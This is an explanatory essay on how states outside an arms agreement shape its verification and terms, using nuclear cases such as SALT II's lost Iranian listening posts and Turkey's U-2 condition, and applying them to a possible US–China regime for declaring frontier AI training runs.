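# How states outside an arms agreement affect verification and restraint, and what this means for frontier AI

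## What is a non-party state, and what would AI arms control involve?

Arms control means agreeing to limit the development, possession or use of a military capability. Some limits are set out in treaties, while others are informal and last only as long as each government sees its rival holding back too. A non-party state, or outside state, is a country that a particular arrangement does not bind. It may have refused to join, been excluded by the members, or not joined yet. Outside states can still affect whether the arrangement works, because the members often need their territory or technology, or need them not to build the weapon the members have given up.

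Researchers and some politicians have proposed similar limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China make the strongest models, so an agreement would most obviously start with those two governments. As of December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI. The evidence on what outside states could do about such a treaty comes partly from nuclear and other arms agreements. The evidence specific to AI comes from proposals, theoretical models, early diplomacy and the location of chip factories and data centres.

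### The law on states outside a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties. It defines a party as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", which normally includes states that have signed the treaty but not yet ratified it.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Lawyers know this basic rule by the maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. The legal commentary *Article 34* traces the maxim to the sovereignty and independence of states.

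The form of consent depends on whether the treaty gives the outside state a duty or a right. Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create the duty and that the outside state expressly accept it in writing. For a right, Article 36 presumes assent until the state indicates otherwise. Suppose a US–China agreement provided for inspections of data centres in Malaysia and also entitled every country to warnings of AI accidents. Malaysia would have a right to the warnings without signing anything, but it would have no duty to admit inspectors until its government agreed in writing. Under Article 37, the United States and China could then change that duty only with Malaysia's consent, unless the three had agreed otherwise.

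Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. Custom usually takes years of consistent practice to form, so written consent is the realistic route for frontier AI. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* notes that the Vienna rules themselves largely codify custom. This matters because the United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

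A state is a non-party only in relation to a particular agreement. China belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but was not a party to New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, where the company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, also belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would be outside a US–China pact on AI.

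### Five roles for an outside state

Outside states affect agreements in different ways, depending on what they have and what they want.

- A host state has monitored objects or monitoring equipment on its territory, as Iran did when American listening posts there tracked Soviet missile tests.
- A supplier state is home to companies that make something the restricted activity needs, such as advanced chips.
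- An outside verifier checks compliance for the parties while remaining free of the limits itself.
- A competitor builds the restricted capability, which gives the parties a reason to stop holding back.
- An advocate or broker presses for limits or carries proposals between rivals, as leaders from 20 countries and the European Union did in September 2026 with a joint call for control of frontier models, which The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes.

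One state can hold several of these roles. South Korea makes memory chips for AI processors, houses data centres and has companies that train large models, so it could be a supplier, host and competitor to the parties of the same agreement. The roles can also conflict. Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to open its laboratories to a verifier that was trying to catch up with them.

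### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a state or company is doing. Verification means using that information and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping its commitments. Gleason (2024), writing on arms control in space, calls both steps "verification", but it helps to separate them. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a new data centre is monitoring, while deciding whether the data centre breaks an agreement is verification. Two governments can look at the same photograph and disagree about whether there is a breach.

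Much of the monitoring in nuclear arms control relies on national technical means, which are a state's own photographic satellites, radars, communications intercept stations, and seismic and acoustic sensors. The United States and Russia have collected most of their compliance information this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. US officials have called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they were confident, though not necessarily certain, of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat.

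The arms control analyst Michael Krepon identifies the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its companion agreement as the first to protect monitoring satellites. In Article XII of that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification. The promise bound only those two countries. Under the rule on third states, the treaty could not oblige a country that hosted a radar or a listening post for one side to keep the site open.

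How much monitoring is enough is partly a political decision. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) recalls the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismic measurements. The governments settled that year for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

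### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections which show compliance also expose secrets, so more inspection is not a simple solution. They consider this the main reason arms control seldom happens.

Their model has two states. One may arm in secret. The other can monitor it, and can respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. A deal saves both of them those costs, and the monitoring state can pass part of the saving to its rival as a reward for compliance. The rival complies if what it stands to lose by cheating is at least as large as what it stands to gain:

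$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here *k* is the cost of an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment. *S* is the saving available as a reward, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The important term is τ, the chance that monitoring catches an attempt before it succeeds. A successful attempt is visible, so the cheater loses the reward whether the attempt succeeds or is caught, with total probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If arming is quick or *G* is large, τ has to be high, which sets a minimum level of transparency.

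There is also a maximum amount of inspection that a state will accept. Inspectors who can see everything may learn where a base is weak or how few shells are in store. Past some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Its rival foresees this and refuses to open up that far. A deal that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

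Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods of rivalry, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The clearest comparison comes from the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The battleship limits didn't need inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. Limits on armies and air forces did need inspectors, and the British feared that inspectors would discover how small Britain's military stockpiles were.

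To be sure that Saddam Hussein had ended Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, inspectors had to enter his palaces and question the security office that hid the programmes. The same office guarded his life, and the United States was meanwhile helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing such inspections, and senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off between transparency and security, though that attributes a lot to one cause.

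Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not tolerate them at its own plants. Later talks produced a narrower scheme, which was enough for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Inspectors watched a single production site, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the prohibited type without revealing the design of other missiles.

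Other scholars blame domestic politics for the scarcity of agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the monitoring that would satisfy them is too dangerous to accept. Both accounts could be partly right, and the cases do not show how much each explains. Coe and Vaynman also propose a remedy that matters more for outside states, a third-party monitor that has full access and reports only whether the inspected state is complying. This would in principle remove the trade-off, but both rivals would have to trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep what it sees secret.

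### A reference case for AI

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, has worked out what such a bargain might look like for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run that used more than an agreed amount of training compute on specified chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Daley does not specify the threshold, but any run above it would be illegal unless its government had declared it and monitors could follow it.

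Under this agreement, both countries could keep building larger models, but neither could surprise the other with one. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something did not match, it could ask for managed access, an inspection with agreed limits on what inspectors see. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

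Compute is sensible to monitor because a frontier training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and some models gain abilities by spending more compute on each answer, without a new training run.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley borrows its contrast between missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian industry, and biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. He places AI clusters between the two because they are big and visible, but the same cluster may run a commercial product, an intelligence task and a military programme. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn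 how fast a country can mobilise its chips, or how a leading laboratory organises its work. An adversary could also store harmless-looking compliance data and use AI tools to extract more from it years later. A government that fears this releases less data, which gives sceptics on the other side grounds to demand more access. Daley wants monitoring channels that show whether a state is complying without revealing anything else, and that let the inspected side check what information has left the building. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state.

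Daley says he deliberately limited the case to two countries. A real regime, he writes, "would depend on cooperation from other states that host relevant chips, cloud services" and capacity for training spread across several sites. Chinese organisations already rent computing capacity in foreign data centres, and the US Commerce Department recently restricted their access to advanced processors there, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. China could order its own companies to declare training runs there, but only the host government could authorise American inspectors to enter the building. If a developer split one run among several countries, each of them would have to consent.

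Daley also assumes that both governments want warning more than secrecy. That is plausible if each expects a small lead to fade. But if the leading country believes its lead could become permanent, it has little reason to sign, and no monitoring technology would change that.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the channel being staffed by generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

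Talks resumed after Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas the term usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. *Urgent* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two steps but calls the subject simply AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,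 says it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel is very different from Daley's regime, because it would carry news of something that had gone wrong, while his regime would give notice of a model before its training began. According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said on 11 November that work on a new round of dialogue had started and that the two countries were still setting up the channel.

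Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. An oral understanding does not meet the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty, though it can still count as informal arms control. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and it does not limit AI development.

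*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that officials use the talks to exchange methods for testing and safeguarding models, without bargaining over limits. It cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who would also seek constraints on both countries' AI development. Asia Society expects technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of 5 December 2026, neither government had announced any limit on frontier AI development or any requirement to declare a training run.

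## How have outside states changed the terms of nuclear agreements?

A US–China agreement on AI would affect many governments outside the talks, and some of them would try to change its terms. Outside governments have tried to change nuclear agreements since the early 1960s, and they sometimes got the wording they asked for. The superpowers may have wanted the same wording anyway, so showing influence in each case requires estimating what they would probably have done without the pressure.

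### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

In March 1962 a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee met in Geneva. Eight of its members belonged to neither Cold War alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a nuclear test ban in their own sub-committee but could not agree on inspection.

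On 9 April the American and British governments told Moscow that any ban needed international verification inside the Soviet Union. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their message adds that they would otherwise go ahead with a series of tests later that month. By the two governments' account, Soviet negotiators had accepted the need for such verification for nearly three years, then changed their minds. Moscow now held that each country's own instruments were enough.

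A week later the eight put forward a joint memorandum. They wanted to end all tests, including those underground, as a British minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1962). Existing national observation posts would supply data to an international commission of scientists. If the commission could not tell what had caused a tremor, the parties "could invite" it to visit the site.

The eight neutral states controlled nothing that a test ban depended on, so they could influence the talks only through opinion. American officials thought that opinion carried some weight. The State Department's *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* predicted that Moscow might add an international commission to its own proposal in order to win over neutral governments.

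Both sides then read the word "could" in the memorandum as supporting their own position. The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation on 19 April, and took it to mean that the country under suspicion would decide whether to let anyone in. United Nations records of the sub-committee show that the Soviet delegation accused the West of reading compulsory inspection into the text, and that at the next meeting the British chairman asked whether the Soviet Union meant that an invitation may be extended or that it will be. The eight asked the powers not to argue over interpretation, which left nobody to settle the question.

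This suited the American delegation. In May it explained its tactics in a confidential cable, the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. The delegates had "carefully hedged" everything they said about the memorandum while appearing to explore it seriously. They had also turned the discussion into an East–West quarrel over interpretation, which deterred the eight from explaining what their own document meant. But the delegates worried that a Soviet draft treaty based on the memorandum would put them in a difficult position, and they advised Washington to relate any new proposal to the memorandum "at least superficially". So the memorandum did restrict how the United States could present its policy.

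Its effect on the policy was smaller. On 27 August 1962 the American and British delegations offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all but underground tests. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, find some concessions to the eight non-aligned states in the comprehensive draft. It gave non-aligned states more seats on the control commission, let countries staff the monitoring posts on their own soil, and allowed inspection teams to consist entirely of non-aligned nationals.

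Jacobson and Stein nevertheless conclude that new science probably influenced the draft more than the memorandum did. Project Vela, an American research programme, had increased confidence that distant stations could detect underground explosions, which made a thinner network acceptable. Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that this network would detect explosions in loose, dry sediment only if they were at least 10 to 20 kilotons. The denser network in the Western draft of 1961 would have detected them from about 7 kilotons. Before the Vela results, however, experts had expected the 1961 network to perform roughly as well as they now expected the thinner one to. The West was therefore accepting about the same risk as it thought it was accepting in March 1962, a month before the eight wrote their memorandum.

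Burma's ambassador, James Barrington, suggested that the commission choose which suspicious tremors to inspect, the one change that would have given neutral states real authority. The Western governments also refused this. The Americans and British wanted to make the choice themselves, and Jacobson and Stein infer that the two governments meant to rely on their own intelligence. The Soviet Union rejected the whole draft because inspection would still be compulsory.

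The other draft would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspectors. A United Nations record of the General Assembly debate that followed shows that both sides already agreed that a ban on these tests didn't need international controls. Moscow objected that a partial ban would legalise underground testing. The eight tried to resolve this by adding a pause in underground tests, which they called "a voluntary restraint". The West refused because the Soviet Union had abandoned an informal pause the year before.

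The two governments disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and according to Jacobson and Stein, the US Senate would not have accepted three. Because the treaty left out underground tests, both governments could sign it in the summer of 1963 without agreeing on a number. The treaty included no scientific commission and no procedure for inviting one.

The superpowers would probably have agreed to a partial ban without the eight. Eisenhower had proposed one in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again in 1961. The Soviet position changed in 1963. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, attributes this to the Cuban missile crisis, which persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation could achieve no more, and to a shared wish to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. Public opinion may have mattered more than the diplomacy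 of the eight. Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, recalls that alarm about radioactive strontium in children's milk made a ban on atmospheric tests popular. A partial ban dealt with most of that problem.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave other governments a much stronger position. It was meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, so it would have been useless if only the superpowers had signed. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany could build the bomb in the near term. According to Cameron, his list included India, Japan, Sweden and Israel. If any of these countries had refused to sign, it would have been a serious loss.

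*Lawrence Weiler* (Kimball and Atlas, 2017) is an interview with one of the American negotiators about what these states wanted. Weiler remembered a "palpable" feeling in the room that the treaty must not divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. Japan worried that inspections would interfere with its nuclear power industry, and the United States sent a team of about six to reassure it. Many governments also wanted the nuclear powers to disarm in return.

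The non-aligned members of the Geneva committee did not press these demands as a bloc. The *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group* (1967) describes a March meeting where their deputies discussed doing so. Mexico's delegate warned that the text would be impossible to change once the superpowers had agreed on a joint draft. He wanted a minimum common position, with new articles on nuclear energy and nuclear-free zones. The Egyptian delegate refused any joint paper, and Brazil offered wording to protect the right to create nuclear-free zones.

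The final Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covered both subjects Mexico had raised. Article IV protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Article VII protects the right to set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons. Individual governments could get results without acting together, probably because the superpowers needed each government's signature. Non-nuclear states also obtained an initial term of 25 years instead of a permanent treaty, and Article VI, which commits the parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

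Some demands failed. Article VI set no deadline for dismantling weapons and no number to dismantle, and Weiler admitted that the drafters had left themselves some "squidgy room". He also regretted that the negotiators had not done more on security assurances, meaning promises to help non-nuclear states under nuclear threat and not to use nuclear weapons against them. Neither superpower was ready to make such promises.

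The superpowers shared an interest in the central prohibition, and Cameron treats that interest as the main reason the treaty exists. Outside pressure appears to have mattered more for the additions. The first American draft had no article on peaceful use, and Weiler doubted that there would ever have been a treaty without one. He called the 25-year term "the final concession we made in order to get a treaty". His account is one participant's memory after half a century, but it is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that outside pressure changed a clause.

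The concessions were small, however. Cameron cites research by the political scientist Dane Swango showing that the link between joining the treaty and receiving nuclear technology was weaker than people usually assume. Parties could continue civil nuclear projects with countries that had not signed, and Washington was reluctant to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil. On disarmament, Cameron draws on Matthew Harries, who argues that enough non-nuclear states valued the security the treaty would bring more than firm commitments to disarm. The wording of Article VI helped them defend an unequal treaty at home.

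The Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term may have helped the non-nuclear states more than its disarmament clause did. The nuclear powers had to seek an extension in 1995, and they made further political commitments to get it. If the treaty had been permanent from the start, the non-nuclear states would have lost that bargaining power in 1968.

These concessions may not count as influence by outside states, because most of the governments that won them later joined and so were bargaining as future members. India never joined, and its refusal did not stop the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Weiler thought the negotiators knew by the end that India would not join, and they went ahead. The treaty came into force in March 1970 without India, Pakistan, Brazil, Israel, South Africa, France or China. Brazil had proposed wording close to Article VII but stayed out for three decades.

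### Allies inside NATO

America's allies had private access to American officials, and Washington did not want to damage NATO for the sake of a treaty. In *Issues of arms control in transatlantic relations (1963–1975)*, Veselov (2024) examines disagreements among the allies over the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and force reductions in Central Europe. He concludes that the United States had the final say in all three, but that its allies significantly affected the negotiations and the content of the agreements.

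West Germany did little to shape the wording of the test ban, but it received a US military commitment in return for its consent. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer feared that renouncing nuclear weapons unilaterally would be a step towards neutrality imposed by the superpowers. To secure his consent, Cameron writes, the United States promised to keep a large force in Germany more or less permanently. McNamara also told Adenauer privately that both countries should continue to expand their forces.

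America's NATO allies influenced the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet negotiators wanted to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone "whatsoever" in order to block American plans for a multilateral force, a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The fleet would have given West Germany a share in nuclear operations. A strict ban might also have ended the training of allied forces to deliver American weapons in wartime. Weiler, an American negotiator, remembered telling the Soviet side privately that the United States would not destroy NATO to get an agreement.

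The superpowers compromised in late 1966. The United States abandoned the fleet project, and West Germany got a permanent seat in a NATO group that consulted on nuclear planning. American negotiators loosened the wording of Articles I and II so that the existing arrangements could continue, and the Soviet Union stopped asking for an explicit ban.

Allied pressure is only part of the explanation. The United States had its own reasons for keeping nuclear weapons in Europe, and Gottemoeller says Moscow accepted them there because it cared most about keeping Germany non-nuclear. Cameron adds that fresh evidence of India moving towards a bomb was needed to persuade both superpowers to accept the compromise. West Germany also lost the fleet that was meant to satisfy its demand for a nuclear role.

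A dispute over inspection is better evidence of allied influence. Members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, wanted its inspectors to do the checking because they saw Euratom as a step towards European unity. Weiler said the Americans had not anticipated this argument, which took longer to settle than almost anything else. Article III allows states to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency individually or together, so the Euratom countries could negotiate as a group. The superpowers had little reason of their own to add that option.

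We can learn less about outsiders from the negotiations on Central Europe, because the allies took part in the formal talks, which opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without a treaty. Any influence the allies had there was on the Western negotiating position.

### West Germany's Pershing IA missiles

By the summer of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would ban their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. West Germany owned 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles in that range, and the United States held their nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union had already dropped its demand for limits on British and French forces, but it wanted the West German missiles eliminated. American negotiators replied that a bilateral treaty could not cover a third country's missiles.

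On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs under the treaty. Many in his party had wanted to keep them, while his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had wanted to give them up. The United States and the Soviet Union announced an agreement in principle on 18 September and signed the treaty in December.

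Kohl's promise let each superpower keep its formal position. The Soviet Union could expect West Germany to give up the missiles, and the United States had not negotiated them away on its ally's behalf. West Germany did not become a party to the treaty, although inspections on its soil required its separate consent.

The promise probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Gottemoeller argues that Moscow wanted the treaty because newer American missiles in Europe, the Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles, could strike its command centres without warning. A Soviet government worried about that might have given way over 72 old missiles. The United States could also have withdrawn the warheads, though this would have strained relations with Bonn somewhat. In this case the outside state made the concession. Kohl removed an obstacle to a treaty between other countries and got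 little new in return.

### When outside pressure worked

States had the most influence over a treaty's wording when the superpowers needed their signatures, which depended on whom the treaty restricted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted the states that were asking for changes, whereas the INF Treaty restricted only the two countries that wrote it. An agreement between the US and China to limit their own training runs would be closer to the INF Treaty. Other governments could bargain as the non-nuclear states did in 1967 only if the US and China also wanted those governments to limit their own AI development.

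States also gained influence by owning something an agreement depended on, but West Germany's experience suggests that such a state is more likely to get assurances alongside a treaty than changes to the treaty itself. The state may come under pressure to give up what it owns.

An outside state with neither advantage can still suggest a compromise, if there is one that both rivals can accept. Vague wording sometimes helps. Both superpowers accepted Article VI partly because it required no specific reduction, and loose language on transfers let them stop arguing about NATO. Vagueness did not help the eight in 1962, because they were vague about the point in dispute, which was whether a government could refuse inspectors.

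Appeals without any of these advantages had a poor record. In 1959, according to Jacobson and Stein, the General Assembly voted 51 to 16 to ask France not to test in the Sahara. France had carried out three nuclear explosions by the end of 1960. That year the Assembly also voted 72 to none to urge the nuclear powers to continue their pause in testing. The Soviet Union voted in favour but resumed testing in September 1961. In the 1980s six governments offered to help monitor a halt to testing, but the offer did not produce a test-ban treaty.

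## What happens when verification depends on a third state's territory?

West Germany had a say in the 1987 INF Treaty because it owned missiles, but Iran and Turkey affected the 1979 SALT II treaty because they bordered the Soviet Union. The United States could monitor Soviet missile tests from Iran, and when it lost access there, senators began to doubt that it could verify SALT II.

### The listening posts in Iran

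Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It capped the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side, which satellites could count fairly well. It also restricted missile improvements, which were harder to monitor. Each side could introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile. According to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979), an existing missile counted as new if its key characteristics changed by more than 5%.

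American analysts needed data from test flights to notice a change that small. Missiles radio back performance readings, called telemetry, during tests. Two CIA posts in northern Iran, together with satellites, had covered most Soviet tests and helped analysts work out a missile's length, diameter and launch weight. The Press (1979) reported that Iran's new Islamic government closed the posts early in 1979. Iran was not a party to the treaty, and its revolution had nothing to do with missile limits.

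In April, senators leaked an estimate by the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, that the United States could not fully replace the posts until 1984. Jake Garn, a Republican senator, said this made SALT II impossible to verify. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, answered that recovering all the lost capability would take until 1983 or 1984, but recovering enough to verify the treaty would take about a year. The New York Times printed both estimates in full in *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979).

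The CIA did not really disagree. *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* (Burt, 1979) reports that the agency's spokesman gave the same two figures the next day and explained that much of what the posts collected was irrelevant to the treaty. Turner would not say whether the United States could verify SALT II. He called that a political question, which annoyed the White House.

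Brown even argued that the United States could verify the treaty from the day it was signed. A new Soviet missile would need about 20 test flights over several years, so American sensors could miss some flights and still detect the programme. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) supported him by listing other sensors, including over-the-horizon radars, satellites that detect exhaust plumes, ships near the impact area and satellites that intercept telemetry. Senator John Glenn, a former astronaut who had studied the question for hundreds of hours, was not convinced and thought Brown was playing down the importance of telemetry.

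### Turkey's condition

The United States already had ground stations in Turkey, but the terrain blocked their view of the launch phase. U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could fly high enough to see over it. According to a newspaper editorial, *A Cold Welcome for the Black Widow* (1979), Washington proposed flying them from a British base in Cyprus into Turkish airspace near the Soviet border. The Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 over its own territory in 1960.

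Turkey belonged to NATO and needed American aid, but it also had a long border with the Soviet Union and had accepted Soviet help with large industrial projects since 1967. *Turkey and US Security Between NATO and the Islamic World* (2023) links Turkey's caution to a 1972 declaration in which the two neighbours made mutual pledges about the use of their territory.

In May 1979 the Turkish Foreign Ministry disclosed that it would allow the flights only if Moscow did not object. *Ecevit Called Irate on Spy-Flight Plea* (Gage, 1979) reported that the prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, was furious at what he saw as an American attempt to link the flights to economic aid. One of his ministers, Hikmet Çetin, wanted an understanding that would show the Turkish public that the Soviet Union had no objection, but said Turkey might refuse even then.

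American diplomats hoped the Soviet government would consent silently, because it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. Carter privately asked Brezhnev for roughly that on the day they signed the treaty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he wanted Brezhnev either to tell the Turks that the Soviet Union would not object or to let the Americans tell them so without contradicting it, but that he did not request approval.

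Brezhnev read his answer from a typed brief. He said the two sides had always agreed to verify by national technical means, and Washington now seemed to be trying to change that principle. He added that he would not change his position even if the Americans offered him reconnaissance flights from Cuba in exchange, because the superpowers could not trade in other states' sovereign rights. He agreed to consider the matter further, but by July the Soviet government had declined through diplomatic channels, as Oberdorfer reported in *Soviet Union Declines to Accept U2 Flights Over Turkey* (1979).

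Washington then offered Turkey a different aircraft, the WB-57, which flew lower and had been used for atmospheric research. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State* recounts the answer Ecevit gave the American ambassador, Ronald Spiers, on 19 September. The Turks liked the WB-57 less than the U-2 because it would take off from Turkish bases with a Turkish crew member on board, which would involve Turkey more deeply in a treaty it had not signed.

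Ecevit was still willing to allow the U-2 flights if the two superpowers shared an understanding that national technical means included such aircraft. But a Soviet official had just told visiting Turkish parliamentarians that Moscow was firmly opposed. Spiers thought the Soviet government could not openly agree to the flights but was unlikely to make trouble over them. Ecevit had the opposite impression, and Turkey would have suffered the consequences if Spiers was wrong.

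SALT II did not settle whether a party could monitor compliance from a third country. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) noted that the treaty did not indicate which collection systems counted as national technical means. Spiers recalled that Soviet officials had not considered such monitoring unlawful but had refused any wording that approved it. Both superpowers could accept this ambiguity until Turkey needed a definite answer.

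Turkey's condition effectively gave the Soviet Union a veto over flights meant to monitor it. The Soviet Union had promised not to interfere with American monitoring, but it could prevent these flights just by telling Turkey that it objected. Paul Henze, who worked on Turkey at the National Security Council, called this "severe bad faith" from a government that claimed to want the treaty. A simpler explanation is that Soviet leaders disliked American spy planes on their border and did not think the treaty depended on the flights.

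### Norway and China

The Soviet refusal increased American interest in Norway, where Norwegian personnel already ran a listening station. Washington planned to combine better ground stations there with an improved satellite. The Norwegian prime minister, Odvar Nordli, said Norway would help "if the United States and the Soviet Union want Norway to play a part". Oberdorfer noted that this might be the same condition Turkey had set. A Norwegian newspaper quoted unnamed authorities who expected no Soviet opposition, but Radio Moscow had already denounced the stations as part of a military presence in Scandinavia.

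In 1979 China tentatively agreed, without asking for Soviet consent, to operate joint stations with the CIA in its western mountains, close to an important Soviet test site (NPR Illinois, 2022). U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, With China's Help* (1981) reported two stations, while Time described one in Xinjiang that had been working for about a year. American technicians installed the equipment and trained Chinese staff, then returned only occasionally. If Time's timing is right, the monitoring began too late to help SALT II in the Senate.

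China was the most willing host, even though Turkey and Norway were American allies and China was not. The most likely reason is that China already regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy and had less to lose by offending it. Brezhnev had warned Carter in Vienna against exploiting that hostility, and had complained that no arms agreement bound China.

### The effect on SALT II

Joe Biden, then a senator, predicted that verification would be the "cutting issue" in the Senate. Glenn considered three reservations. The first would urge Moscow not to encrypt telemetry, and the second would require the administration to tell Congress whenever it accused the Soviet Union of cheating. The third would require advance notice of every Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, so that American ships, aircraft and satellites could be in position to observe it. Advance notice would have partly made up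 for the loss of monitoring sites in Iran, but State Department aides expected Moscow to refuse it, and the treaty's supporters feared that reopening the talks would kill the treaty.

Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, had withheld judgement in June because of the lost posts. In July he told the Senate that briefings in Washington had satisfied him that no violation large enough to affect the strategic balance could escape detection, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). The columnist Cord Meyer claimed in *The Verification Gap* (1979) that Toon had relied on assurances about Turkey and might change his mind, but Toon mentioned only the briefings in his opening testimony.

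In October the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the United States could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Confidence was lower for the limits on missile improvements, and low for a few provisions. The committee called parts of the American monitoring system "fragile" and wanted back-ups. But it found that the treaty made monitoring easier overall, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked.

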